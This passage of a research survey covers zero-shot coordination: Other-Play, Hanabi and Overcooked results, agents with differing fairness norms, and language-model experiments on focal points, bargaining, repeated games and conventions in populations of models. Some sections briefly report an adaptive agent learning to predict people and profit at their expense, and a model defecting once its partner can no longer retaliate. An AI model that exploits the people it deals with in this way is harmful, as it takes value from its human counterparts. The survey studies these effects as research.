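*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating, and both get 1 if they pull the same one. If the levers have no labels, the players can only guess, so they average 0.1. In a second version of the game, matching on one of the levers pays 0.9 instead of 1.

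Agents trained in self-play have no reason to use the changed lever, because each of the other nine pays more. But a stranger can't know which of the nine a partner has settled on. If both players choose among them at random, they can expect

$$9\times\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2\times 1=\tfrac{1}{9}\approx 0.11$$

Only one lever pays 0.9, so both players can identify it and earn 0.9 every time by choosing it. If each player picks the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, their expected payoff is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is highest when q is 1. That lever would still be the better choice if it paid only 0.12, because picking at random among the other nine earns an average of 1/9, or about 0.11.

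Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to this choice. It starts from the *symmetries* of a game, meaning the ways of relabelling its actions and situations that leave the game unchanged. Swapping two levers that each pay 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. If J is the shared score, π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies, and φ is a symmetry drawn at random, Other-Play looks for the strategies that maximise

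$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

The program gives each agent its own random relabelling of the game at the start of every training episode. If both agents begin to favour the seventh lever, "seventh" means a different lever to each of them in most episodes, so the habit earns only 0.11 on average and disappears. Pulling the 0.9 lever together always earns 0.9, because no symmetry moves that lever. In 30 training runs, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed with agents they hadn't trained with, while Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both.

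The odd lever is like the bus shelter among the famous hotels. Other-Play picks it in much the same way as team reasoning does, by searching for a rule that succeeds if both players follow it. The agent doesn't need to know what its partner finds obvious or how its partner thinks, so Other-Play partly addresses the earlier worry that coordination skill is really skill at understanding people.

A serious drawback of the method is that it ignores what labels mean. Hu and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as a special case of Schelling's problem in which the players share no meaningful labels. An Other-Play agent would treat Grand Central and nine equally good street corners as interchangeable, and would meet its partner one time in ten. Hu and colleagues also prove that if actions have no labels, no learning rule does better with an Other-Play partner than Other-Play itself. But the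 designers still have to agree to use Other-Play, which is itself a coordination problem.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number, and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can also use hints as a code. Hu and colleagues examined one self-play agent that hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Since swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, Other-Play discourages codes that depend on a particular colour.

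Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the neural network's design. The first was a leading self-play method at the time. The other three added Other-Play to it, added an extra task of predicting which cards were playable, or did both.

| Training method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 24.0 | 2.5 |
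| With Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| With the prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| With both | 24.1 | 22.1 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. In cross-play, the prediction task helped slightly more than Other-Play did, perhaps because it encouraged agents to act on the literal information a hint gives about a card. Other-Play also still allowed agents to use some codes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't affect this rule because it treats them all alike.

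Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. On matched decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two. The test was small and used only one agent of each kind. But the self-play agent had averaged about 21 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so a good score with unfamiliar agents did not guarantee a good score with people.

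Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, reported a similar problem in a game based on Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and must avoid getting in each other's way. Agents trained in self-play, or in a population of other agents, did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a model that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The same pattern held with real people, though less strongly, and most of the advantage of the agents designed for human play came from adapting to what the person was doing.

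*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by imitation models with the human games that Carroll and colleagues had collected, and found that the models did not cover the full range of human behaviour. An agent that coordinates well with such a model may therefore be unprepared for some real people.

The gap in Overcooked scores between familiar and unfamiliar partners depends heavily on the kitchen layout. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports scores for a standard algorithm over ten training runs. In the Coordination Ring layout, agents averaged 287 in self-play and 41 in cross-play. In Cramped Room, the averages were 253 and 187.

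### Zero-shot coordination in 2025 and 2026

In Hanabi, at least, researchers have almost closed the gap for agents trained with the same method. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, did this by changing one setting of a standard algorithm, the size of its *entropy bonus*. This bonus rewards an agent for varying its choices while it learns. If it is large enough, one lucky meeting at the seventh place can't grow into a habit, because the small advantage of returning there doesn't outweigh the reward for variety. Only preferences that the game itself supports survive. After training, the researchers remove the randomness by having each agent always take the action it favours most.

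With a small bonus, two-player Hanabi agents averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a bonus five times as large, they averaged 24.48 and 24.45, so they became compatible with strangers with almost no loss in self-play score. The best specialised method had reached 24.30 in cross-play. In five-player games, a larger bonus and a different network design together raised the average cross-play score from 0.3 to 23.6.

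A guessing game shows where this approach works and where it fails. Ann sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Ben has to guess which it is. A correct guess adds 10 points to their shared score, and a wrong one subtracts 10. Ann can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Ben the pet, or end the game for a score of 1. Ben can decline to guess, also for a score of 1.

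Self-play agents use the light as a code and score 10. But about half of them learn that "on" means cat, and the rest learn that it means dog. Two agents with opposite codes score −10, so the average across random partners is 0. Showing the pet scores 7 with any sensible partner, and agents trained with a large entropy bonus learn to do this.

If showing the pet takes 8 points off the score instead of 3, it still leaves a score of 2, which is better than ending the game for 1. But agents trained with a large bonus now end the game. Ben's choices during training are so random that he sometimes guesses wrong even after seeing the pet, so Ann learns that showing him isn't worth the lost points. Forkel and colleagues found a similar problem in Yokai, a newer test of zero-shot coordination, where agents became compatible only when the bonus was so large that they could no longer play well.

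Another difficulty is that agents built to the same specification may differ in many details of their code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai and kept the 11 that played competently with their training partners. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging, although one team wrote all the versions and used the same basic learning algorithm in each.

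Other work relaxes the assumptions behind these methods. Other-Play needs to know a game's symmetries, which Cui and colleagues point out are computationally hard to find. They obtained competitive results in Hanabi without using them, by training all levels of a level-k reasoning hierarchy at once. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, object that zero-shot coordination assumes the game is common knowledge, which is rarely true outside the laboratory. They trained agents on many related problems, with only noisy observations of each, and report that these agents coordinated well with new partners.

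*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses the case where every option is equally good, so Other-Play cannot single one out. Its agents read each other's attention and converge on whatever both are attending to, much as two people might settle on a café table by noticing where the other is looking. Unlike Other-Play, the method requires each agent to observe something about its partner's thinking.

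### Is common interest the easy case?

In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis at University College London, Baumann (2022) argues that games of pure common interest are a particularly easy case. He accepts that they are a step towards cooperative agents, but thinks they leave out the harder problems that arise when interests partly conflict, such as bargaining, mistrust, deception and commitment. Real relationships almost always involve some conflict, so success in Hanabi might be weak evidence of how agents will treat each other in a market or a negotiation.

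Part of the reply is that coordination is hard even when interests coincide. Researchers needed a series of specialised methods to raise cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi from 2.5 to above 24, and they have had less success in Yokai. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) finds that leading language models still fail at much simpler shared-reward games. A stronger reply is that shared interests make these games safe as well as easier. Nobody gains from deceiving a partner in Hanabi, so an agent that gets better at it learns no deception. If the aim is differential progress, it makes sense to work on problems whose solutions are hard to misuse, even if they aren't the hardest in the field.

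This reply justifies research on shared-reward games, but it doesn't show that the resulting skill will be enough, or remain safe, in other settings. Other-Play maximises one score that both players share. If Ann's agent and Ben's agent have different payoffs, they have no shared score until someone decides how to weigh Ann's gain against Ben's. Baumann observes that people may disagree about what is fair even when everyone knows all the payoffs.

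### When agents follow different welfare functions

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when independently trained agents follow different ideas of fairness. Its simplest example is an asymmetric battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to attend either a Bach or a Stravinsky concert together.

| Asymmetric game | Ben: Bach | Ben: Stravinsky |
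|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the symmetric version, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the shared fair coin ranks highest under every impartial welfare function, meaning one whose ranking doesn't depend on which player is which. In the asymmetric game, three well-known impartial rules each lead to a different choice. The utilitarian rule maximises the total payoff, the egalitarian rule maximises the lower payoff, and the Nash rule maximises the product of the players' gains over failing to agree, which gives a payoff of 0 here.

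| Rule | Bach (4, 1) | Stravinsky (2, 2) | Fair coin (3, 1.5 on average) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: total | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | Bach |
| Egalitarian: lower payoff | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Stravinsky |
| Nash: product | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Fair coin |

A fair coin is the best coin under the Nash rule. If a coin picks Bach with probability w, Ann expects 2 + 2w and Ben expects 2 − w. The product of these, 4 + 2w − 2w², is highest when w is one half.

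These rules still exclude some demands. Suppose the two concerts were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11) points to Ann and Ben. Ben would prefer the second by one point, but the first has the higher total, minimum and product, and Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial rule would favour the second. In the game with (4, 1) and (2, 2), however, Ann can defend her favourite concert by appealing to the total, and Ben can defend his by appealing to equality. Stastny and colleagues call such a conflict between principles *normative disagreement*.

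They trained agents in four environments, two of which had a single obvious way to cooperate and two of which did not.

- In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect.
- In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. Each coin earns its collector 1, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. Both do well if they collect only their own colour.
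- The iterated asymmetric game repeats the choice between Bach and Stravinsky.
- The asymmetric bargaining Coin Game has "cooperation" coins, which both players must collect together, and "disagreement" coins, which only the player of the matching colour can collect. Always collecting the cooperation coins gives the highest total but benefits one player more. A more equal rule would let the other player take some disagreement coins as well.

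Stastny and colleagues used two learning algorithms. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA) has no explicit welfare function, and has each agent account for how its own changes will affect what its partner learns next. *Approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT) trains an agent to cooperate in the way that maximises a chosen welfare function, and also trains a way of punishing. The agent cooperates until it detects a defection, then punishes its partner for a time. They ran amTFT with a utilitarian rule and with an *inequity-averse* rule, which subtracts a penalty from the total when the players' rewards diverge.

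To compare different games without favouring one rule, they scored each result by whichever rule gave it the higher score. A result that was best under at least one rule scored 1, and a complete failure to cooperate scored 0. So (4, 1) and (2, 2) can both count as full success, but attending different concerts can't.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents typically cooperated in cross-play as well as in self-play. In the two bargaining games, cross-play scores were somewhat lower than self-play scores when both agents followed the same welfare function, and much lower when they followed different ones. The table below shows the average cross-play scores for amTFT in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. The last row and column are for agents that could follow either welfare function.

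| Cross-play score | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: open to both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent was utilitarian and the second inequity-averse, cooperation almost disappeared. When the roles were reversed, they worked well together. This is probably because an inequity-averse agent takes disagreement coins only when it is falling behind, and a utilitarian partner mistakes this for defection and punishes it. If the utilitarian agent is the one falling behind, it doesn't claim any extra coins, so its partner has nothing to punish.

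The concert game shows that agents can fail even without punishment. Neither player gains by attending a different concert from the other, so neither is tempted to cheat. A utilitarian agent goes to hear Bach, an egalitarian one goes to hear Stravinsky, and both get 0 but keep following their principles. This happens even if each agent's principle favours the other player, just as the students in Chicago failed to match when both were giving up ten cents.

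LOLA agents failed similarly, though they were given no principle. Different training runs settled on different concerts, as self-play agents settle on different levers. In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA runs were close to the egalitarian outcome, so disagreement caused little extra loss. The other comparisons also benefited from some selection, because Stastny and colleagues discarded amTFT runs that were meant to be utilitarian but learned the egalitarian outcome, and LOLA runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins.

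### Agents that can follow more than one norm

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster and colleagues (2020) studied conventions among agents with different preferences. These agents were *model-free*, meaning that they learned from reward without building an explicit model of their environment. Stastny and colleagues cite this work, but say that research on norms has paid much less attention to whether agents that already follow different norms can overcome the disagreement.

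Their own solution is a *norm-adaptive* agent, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. They give amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one.

1. It picks a welfare function from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and cooperates in the way that function recommends.
2. If its partner behaves differently, it checks whether the behaviour fits another welfare function.
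3. If it does, the agent treats this as disagreement and picks again from its set.
4. If it doesn't, the agent treats the behaviour as defection and punishes it.

Checking for disagreement first prevents the agent from punishing a partner for following another reasonable rule. In the table above, a utilitarian agent scored 0.12 with an inequity-averse partner but 0.69 with a partner open to both rules. Two agents open to both rules scored 0.91. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents accepted no welfare function in common.

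Suppose Ann's agent accepts both the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule, while Ben's accepts only the egalitarian one. If Ann's agent starts with the utilitarian rule, it goes to hear Bach while Ben's goes to hear Stravinsky. Ann's agent recognises the disagreement and picks again from its two rules, repeating this until it picks the egalitarian one and the agents meet. Ben's agent never changes, so they can settle only on the rule it accepts.

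If both agents were open to both rules and picked each with equal probability, they would settle on each concert half the time. Ignoring early mismatches, Ann would average 3 and Ben 1.5. If Ben's agent accepts only the egalitarian rule, both get 2, so Ben gains 0.5 and Ann loses 1. If instead Ann's agent accepts only the utilitarian rule, she gets 4 and Ben gets 1. If both agents are rigid, both people get 0, like stubborn players in the game of Chicken.

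Ben's agent has exploited Ann's here, but Ann isn't worse off than she would be without coordination. She gets 2, and the most she could guarantee herself by randomising is about 1.33. Stastny and colleagues also point out that adding a welfare function to an agent's set never makes either player worse off if the partner's behaviour is fixed. Openness becomes a disadvantage when the partner's designer knows about it and responds by choosing a rigid agent.

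### Robustness and exploitability

An agent can be partly open by picking its preferred rule more often. Suppose that Ann's agent picks the utilitarian rule 90% of the time, that Ben's picks each rule half the time, and that both pick again after every mismatch. Each attempt succeeds with probability

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5=0.5$$

This is the same as if both were even-handed, but nine out of ten agreements are now for Bach. Ann averages 3.8 and Ben 1.1. Ann's bias adds no delay and shifts most of the benefit to her. If Ben's agent responds by picking the egalitarian rule 90% of the time, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The agents are then again equally likely to settle on either concert, but they average about 4.6 mismatches before they agree, up from one.

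Stastny and colleagues prove that some version of this tradeoff is unavoidable. In the repeated concert game, it is an equilibrium for both agents to follow the utilitarian rule, and another for both to follow the egalitarian rule. In each case, neither player can gain by departing from the rule alone. If Ann's utilitarian agent plays Ben's egalitarian one, Ann can't average more than 2. Otherwise she could do better by using her utilitarian agent when both were supposed to follow the egalitarian rule, and that rule would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Ben can't average more than 1.

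These limits imply a minimum rate of failure. Let a be the share of rounds in which both hear Bach and b the share in which both hear Stravinsky. Then

$$4a+2b\le 2\quad\text{and}\quad a+2b\le 1$$

The largest value of a + b is 2/3, reached when a and b are both 1/3. So if Ann's and Ben's agents follow different rules and neither can be exploited in this way, they must miss each other at least a third of the time. If they meet more than two-thirds of the time, at least one player can gain by insisting on their own rule.

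The loss can be much larger if agents respond to the first departure from their rule with permanent punishment, which is one way to make the rule an equilibrium. If two such agents follow different rules, each sees the other's behaviour as a violation, and they punish each other for the rest of the game. Baumann recommends proportionate punishments for this reason, along with agents that can settle for partial cooperation when they can't fully agree.

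This is harder when agents know less about each other. In these experiments, each agent knew its partner's rewards and had a correct model of the game, and the researchers supplied the list of acceptable welfare functions. Outside such experiments, a company could choose whichever respectable principle benefited it most, and its agent would behave exactly like one whose designers believed in it. Checking that a partner's demand fits some impartial rule would rule out (1, 11) in the earlier example, but it wouldn't show why Ben's agent always appeals to equality.

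Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about which principle to use. They also describe *higher-order norms*, rules for resolving disagreements between norms. For example, Ann's and Ben's designers could agree in advance that their agents will toss a fair coin whenever the utilitarian and egalitarian rules conflict. Neither agent would then gain by being rigid, as long as both kept to the agreement. But the Nash rule recommends a fair coin in this game, so Ann's designers might hold out for a coin that favours Bach.

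## Experiments with language models

Unlike an Other-Play agent, a language model learns from text that people wrote, which contains a good deal of information about what a station or a Saturday night means to them. The model might therefore find human focal points without any practice.

### Questions written for people

Aharon and colleagues gave language models the 14 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had asked people in Amsterdam and the 14 they had asked people in Nottingham. They kept the three original instructions, which were to pick, guess or match. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 with each of three orderings of the options.

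The main analysis covers seven models with openly available weights: Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, Qwen 2 and 2.5 with 72 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. The full set has more than 20 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

Aharon and colleagues pooled the seven models' answers. When free to pick any answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When told to match each other, they did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. The table gives the normalised coordination index for people and for two families of models. Random choice scores 1 on this index. "Plain" means the original question with little added, and "culture" is a prompt described below.

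| Group and prompt | Amsterdam: pick | Amsterdam: match | Nottingham: pick | Nottingham: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama, plain | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen, plain | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |
| Llama, culture | 2.34 | 2.59 | 2.48 | 2.66 |
| Qwen, culture | 2.98 | 2.80 | 2.47 | 2.31 |

Models from one family agree more than a mixed group does, as one would expect from their similar training. In these figures, Llama even scores higher than people in Nottingham, although the paper's own discussion of single families ranks people higher there.

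Coordination skill shows in the gain over free picks, as in the experiment by Mehta and colleagues, so a high score in the "match" columns is not enough to show it. People gain much more than the models, whose agreement comes mostly from being alike. Trying to match raises people's index by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. It raises Llama's by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both cities.

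One Nottingham question offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who were trying to match mostly chose money and scored 4.33, close to the maximum of 5. The models tended to choose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored without being asked to match.

Similarity helps an agent coordinate with copies of itself, but not with people. Aharon and colleagues also mixed answers from GPT-oss-120B with answers from people. On the matching questions, the group's index fell by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham compared with people alone. In an even mixture, about half the pairs consist of a person and the model. If the model agrees with itself about as well as people agree with each other, nearly all of the drop comes from those pairs, so their index falls about twice as far as the group's. In Nottingham, that would lower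 it from 2.18 to about 0.44, well below chance.

### Culture, salience and overthinking

The "culture" prompt told the model that it came from Nottingham or Amsterdam, that its partner was a person from the same city, and that it should choose with that in mind. The prompt raised agreement in both model families (see table), and Aharon and colleagues report that it brought the mixed group of models up to or above the human level. It did less to improve the gap between picking and matching, which became negative for Qwen.

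The culture prompt worked best where people relied on a widely shared custom. When asked to choose among five times of the week, the overwhelming majority of people who wanted to match chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. With the culture prompt, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74. The prompt also reduced the loss from mixing GPT-oss-120B with people, from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam. But the culture prompt differed from the plain prompt in two ways, because the plain prompt had also described the partner as another language model.

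Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People converged on Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, and the culture prompt did not help. A different prompt recommending the option least like the others moved them to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their index rose to 2.86, close to the human figure of 2.88.

The two groups were now equally well coordinated, but on different places. Suppose 75% of people choose Florida and 75% of models choose Ontario, with the rest spread evenly. Two people match about 58% of the time, as do two models, but a person and a model match only about 11% of the time. The coordination index of a group of models therefore does not predict how well they will coordinate with people.

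GPT-oss can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. Aharon and colleagues found no clear improvement in coordination at higher effort, and sometimes a decline. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list. Choosing the first option would be a good convention if both players saw the options in the same order, but the researchers had shuffled them.

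In other cases the model's choice rested on a reason that few partners would share. People mostly guessed 2000 when the options were the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000. Many models tended to choose 1979, the only prime number in the set. With the culture prompt and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, which is a better answer if the partner follows football. More knowledge gives a model more reasons to single out an option, but it still has to predict which reason its partner will think of.

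The same limit appeared when Aharon and colleagues asked models to predict where missing hikers had been found, using maps of 65 real incidents. The best prompt about human behaviour and striking features of the terrain reduced the average error by only 11 metres. The reduction was larger, 170 metres out of 2,580, on the 36 incidents where another model judged that the hiker had ended up near such a feature. A rescuer could not identify those incidents in the same way, because the judging model was told where the hiker was found.

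### The Bargaining Table

All the questions so far pay both players equally. Aharon and colleagues also tested GPT-oss on the Bargaining Table, a relative of the disk game described earlier. Two players have bases on a nine-by-nine board with disks of various values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disk, the player it is assigned to gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. For a disk worth 10, the payoffs are as follows.

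| One disk worth 10 | Ben: give it to Ann | Ben: give it to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: give it to Ann** | 10, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Ann: give it to Ben** | −2, −2 | 0, 10 |

This is a battle of the sexes in which the player who gives way gets nothing. If Ann thinks Ben will let her have the disk with probability r, claiming it earns her 10r − 2(1 − r) on average, and giving it away earns her −2r. Claiming is better whenever r is above 1/7, so a selfish player should claim a disk even when fairly sure that the partner will claim it too.

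The disks' positions suggest a peaceful way to divide them. On one board, the disks nearer to the blue base are worth 6 in total, and so are those nearer to the other base. Each player gets 6 if both assign every disk to the nearer base, but loses 2.4 if both claim everything.

GPT-oss played the blue side against moves recorded from students in an earlier study by Mizrahi and colleagues, so no opponent could learn how the model played and take advantage of it. The table compares the model with other blue players that also faced recorded human moves. The "greedy" prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff. The adaptive agent is a program that Mizrahi and colleagues trained, using data from other students, to maximise its own payoff.

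| Blue player | Blue player's mean payoff | Human partner's mean payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 23.85 | 27.63 | 51.47 |
| Rule: nearer base gets the disk | 31.69 | 33.90 | 65.59 |
| Rule: claim every disk | 37.46 | −11.09 | 26.38 |
| Adaptive agent | 36.11 | 16.01 | 52.12 |
| GPT-oss-20B, plain prompt | 28.47 | 18.81 | 47.28 |
| GPT-oss-20B, greedy prompt | 25.25 | 15.00 | 40.25 |
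| GPT-oss-120B, plain prompt | 28.53 | 32.03 | 60.56 |
| GPT-oss-120B, greedy prompt | 27.32 | 31.51 | 58.83 |

Under the plain prompt, the larger model earned almost exactly what the smaller one did, but human partners earned 32.03 with the larger model and 18.81 with the smaller one. Nearly all the benefit of better coordination therefore went to the human partner. This is encouraging for those who worry that a more capable model will take more for itself in a mixed-motive game.

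The adaptive agent's results, by contrast, are a reason for caution. It earned 12 more than a person in the same seat, but its partner earned nearly 12 less, so the total barely changed. The program had learned to predict people and used its predictions to gain at their expense. GPT-oss-120B did not do this, but that may be because the two systems had different goals, not because they differed in their ability to predict people.

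### How much the larger model gave away

The published averages are enough to estimate how GPT-oss divided the disks. When both sides claim everything, each loses 20.8, which is 20% of the disks' total value, so all the disks together are worth 104. Against the rule that claims every disk, the human partners lost 11.09, which is 20% of what they had claimed, so they had claimed disks worth about 55.4 and left the blue player about 48.6.

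Let a be the value of the disks that the person claimed and the model conceded, and b the value of the disks that the person left and the model claimed. The players disagreed about everything else, so their payoffs were

$$\text{person}=a-0.2(104-a-b),\qquad \text{model}=b-0.2(104-a-b)$$

For the plain prompt, these equations give a = 26.9 and b = 36.6 for the 20B model, and a = 38.2 and b = 34.7 for the 120B model. The larger model gave up about 1.8 it could have had and saved about 1.9 in penalties by disputing less, so its own payoff hardly changed.

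If we count the disks that both players tried to give away, the smaller model claimed about 65 of the 104 points for itself and the larger one, with 120B parameters, about 52. The greedy prompt, which told the models to maximise their own payoff, changed these figures to about 66 and 51. It did not make the larger model greedier, and that model earned ten points less than the crude rule of claiming everything.

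Suppose a person knew how GPT-oss-120B plays under the plain prompt and claimed every disk. The model chooses without seeing its partner's move, so its choices would stay the same. The person would collect the 52 points the model concedes and lose 20% of the 52 it claims, for a payoff of about 42, while the model's side would lose about 10. The same strategy against the 20B model would earn the person only about 26.

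By this estimate, the model that coordinates better is also easier to exploit. Stastny and colleagues proved a similar tradeoff for agents with different welfare functions. The estimate covers only a single meeting, and a model that saw its partner grab everything might respond in the next one. But if a company uses the same model in thousands of negotiations, its counterparts can learn how the model plays before the model learns anything about them.

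### Taking turns

Models that meet repeatedly can take turns, as people can. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and contemporaries such as Claude 2 and Llama 2 play ten-round games with each other and with simple programs. In their version of the battle of the sexes, a match gave one player 10 points and the other 7, and a mismatch gave both players nothing. Two players who take turns getting the 10 average 8.5 points each per round.

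GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in this game it tended to keep choosing its own favourite, even when its partner alternated. A player who does this matches the partner's choice every other round and averages 5, while the partner averages 3.5. GPT-4's stubbornness therefore lowered its own score as well as its partner's, so it wasn't successfully exploiting its partner.

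GPT-4 could predict its partner's next move when asked, and it began to alternate when prompted to make that prediction before choosing. The same prompt improved its coordination with human players. The prompt made GPT-4 use information it already had. The improvement therefore came from understanding the partner, which is a dual-use capability.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares more recent models. It covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, including two versions of the battle of the sexes with the same payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10). Sixteen mostly cheaper models, among them GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek R1, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, such as always choosing one option or alternating. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1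 Pro, played only fixed strategies, and only once in each condition.

The models' coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with little difference between developers. These rates are hard to judge because Affonso's figure pools six games, including matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by avoiding a match. A model that matched every time in the other five games and half the time in matching pennies would score about 0.92 if the games counted equally. The pooled rate also does not distinguish models that alternated in the battle of the sexes from those that simply gave in.

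Cooperation varied far more than coordination. In prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Some of this gap may be due to their different opponents, because GPT-5 Nano played other models as well as fixed strategies, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies. Still, models with similar coordination rates behaved very differently when they could gain at a partner's expense. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in each of the first nine rounds, but in none of them in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

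A developer's new model may behave differently from its previous one. Affonso found that cooperation in OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. People who test a model on coordination games learn little about how it will act when interests diverge, and they may have to test again after every update.

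### Conventions in populations of models

Two models that interact repeatedly can settle on a pattern of their own, and so can a population in which no member sees the whole group. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied this with the *naming game*. In each round, two agents drawn from the population each pick a name from a list. They gain if the names match and lose if they don't. An agent remembers only its own recent encounters and isn't told that it belongs to a larger group.

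The researchers ran populations of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents started without a convention and came to use a single name throughout the population, which is the simplest form of convention in Lewis's sense.

Some names became the convention more often than chance would predict, even when an agent with no history showed no preference among them. Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*. It could arise if agents treat all names alike at first but abandon some more quickly than others after a failed match. Thousands of encounters would then magnify a difference too small to notice in one agent. A developer who checks each agent for bias separately could miss it.

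A systematic lean towards some conventions matters little when all names are equally good. But in the bargaining models described earlier, one group got a larger share, and chance decided which. If populations of language models have such a lean, the same group could lose every time the process is repeated.

### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name, whatever their partners did. A large enough minority of these agents overturned the established convention. The minority had to be much larger for some conventions than for others, and the size needed also depended on the model.

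A simple calculation shows how a minority can be enough. Suppose that a fraction c of a large population always uses the new name, and that every other agent uses whichever name most of its last three partners used. If a fraction x of the whole population uses the new name, an ordinary agent has met it at least twice in three encounters with probability 3x² − 2x³. The population can rest only where

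$$x=c+(1-c)(3x^2-2x^3)$$

When c is below 1/9, one solution has most agents still using the old name. Above 1/9, that solution disappears and everyone ends up with the new name, so about 11% of the population is enough to change the convention. With a memory of five partners, the figure is about 17%, and it approaches half as memories grow longer. These agents are much simpler than language models, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not predict a threshold for any real system.

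The committed agents succeed because the others are good at coordinating. An agent that ignored its partners would not change its convention under pressure, but it could not learn one either. Whether changing the others' convention counts as exploitation depends on who gains, and in the naming game nobody does. The minority fails in most of its encounters until the population shifts, the majority suffers some mismatches, and afterwards everyone earns what they earned before. This is disruption rather than exploitation. It could do real damage, but self-interested agents have no reason to attempt it.

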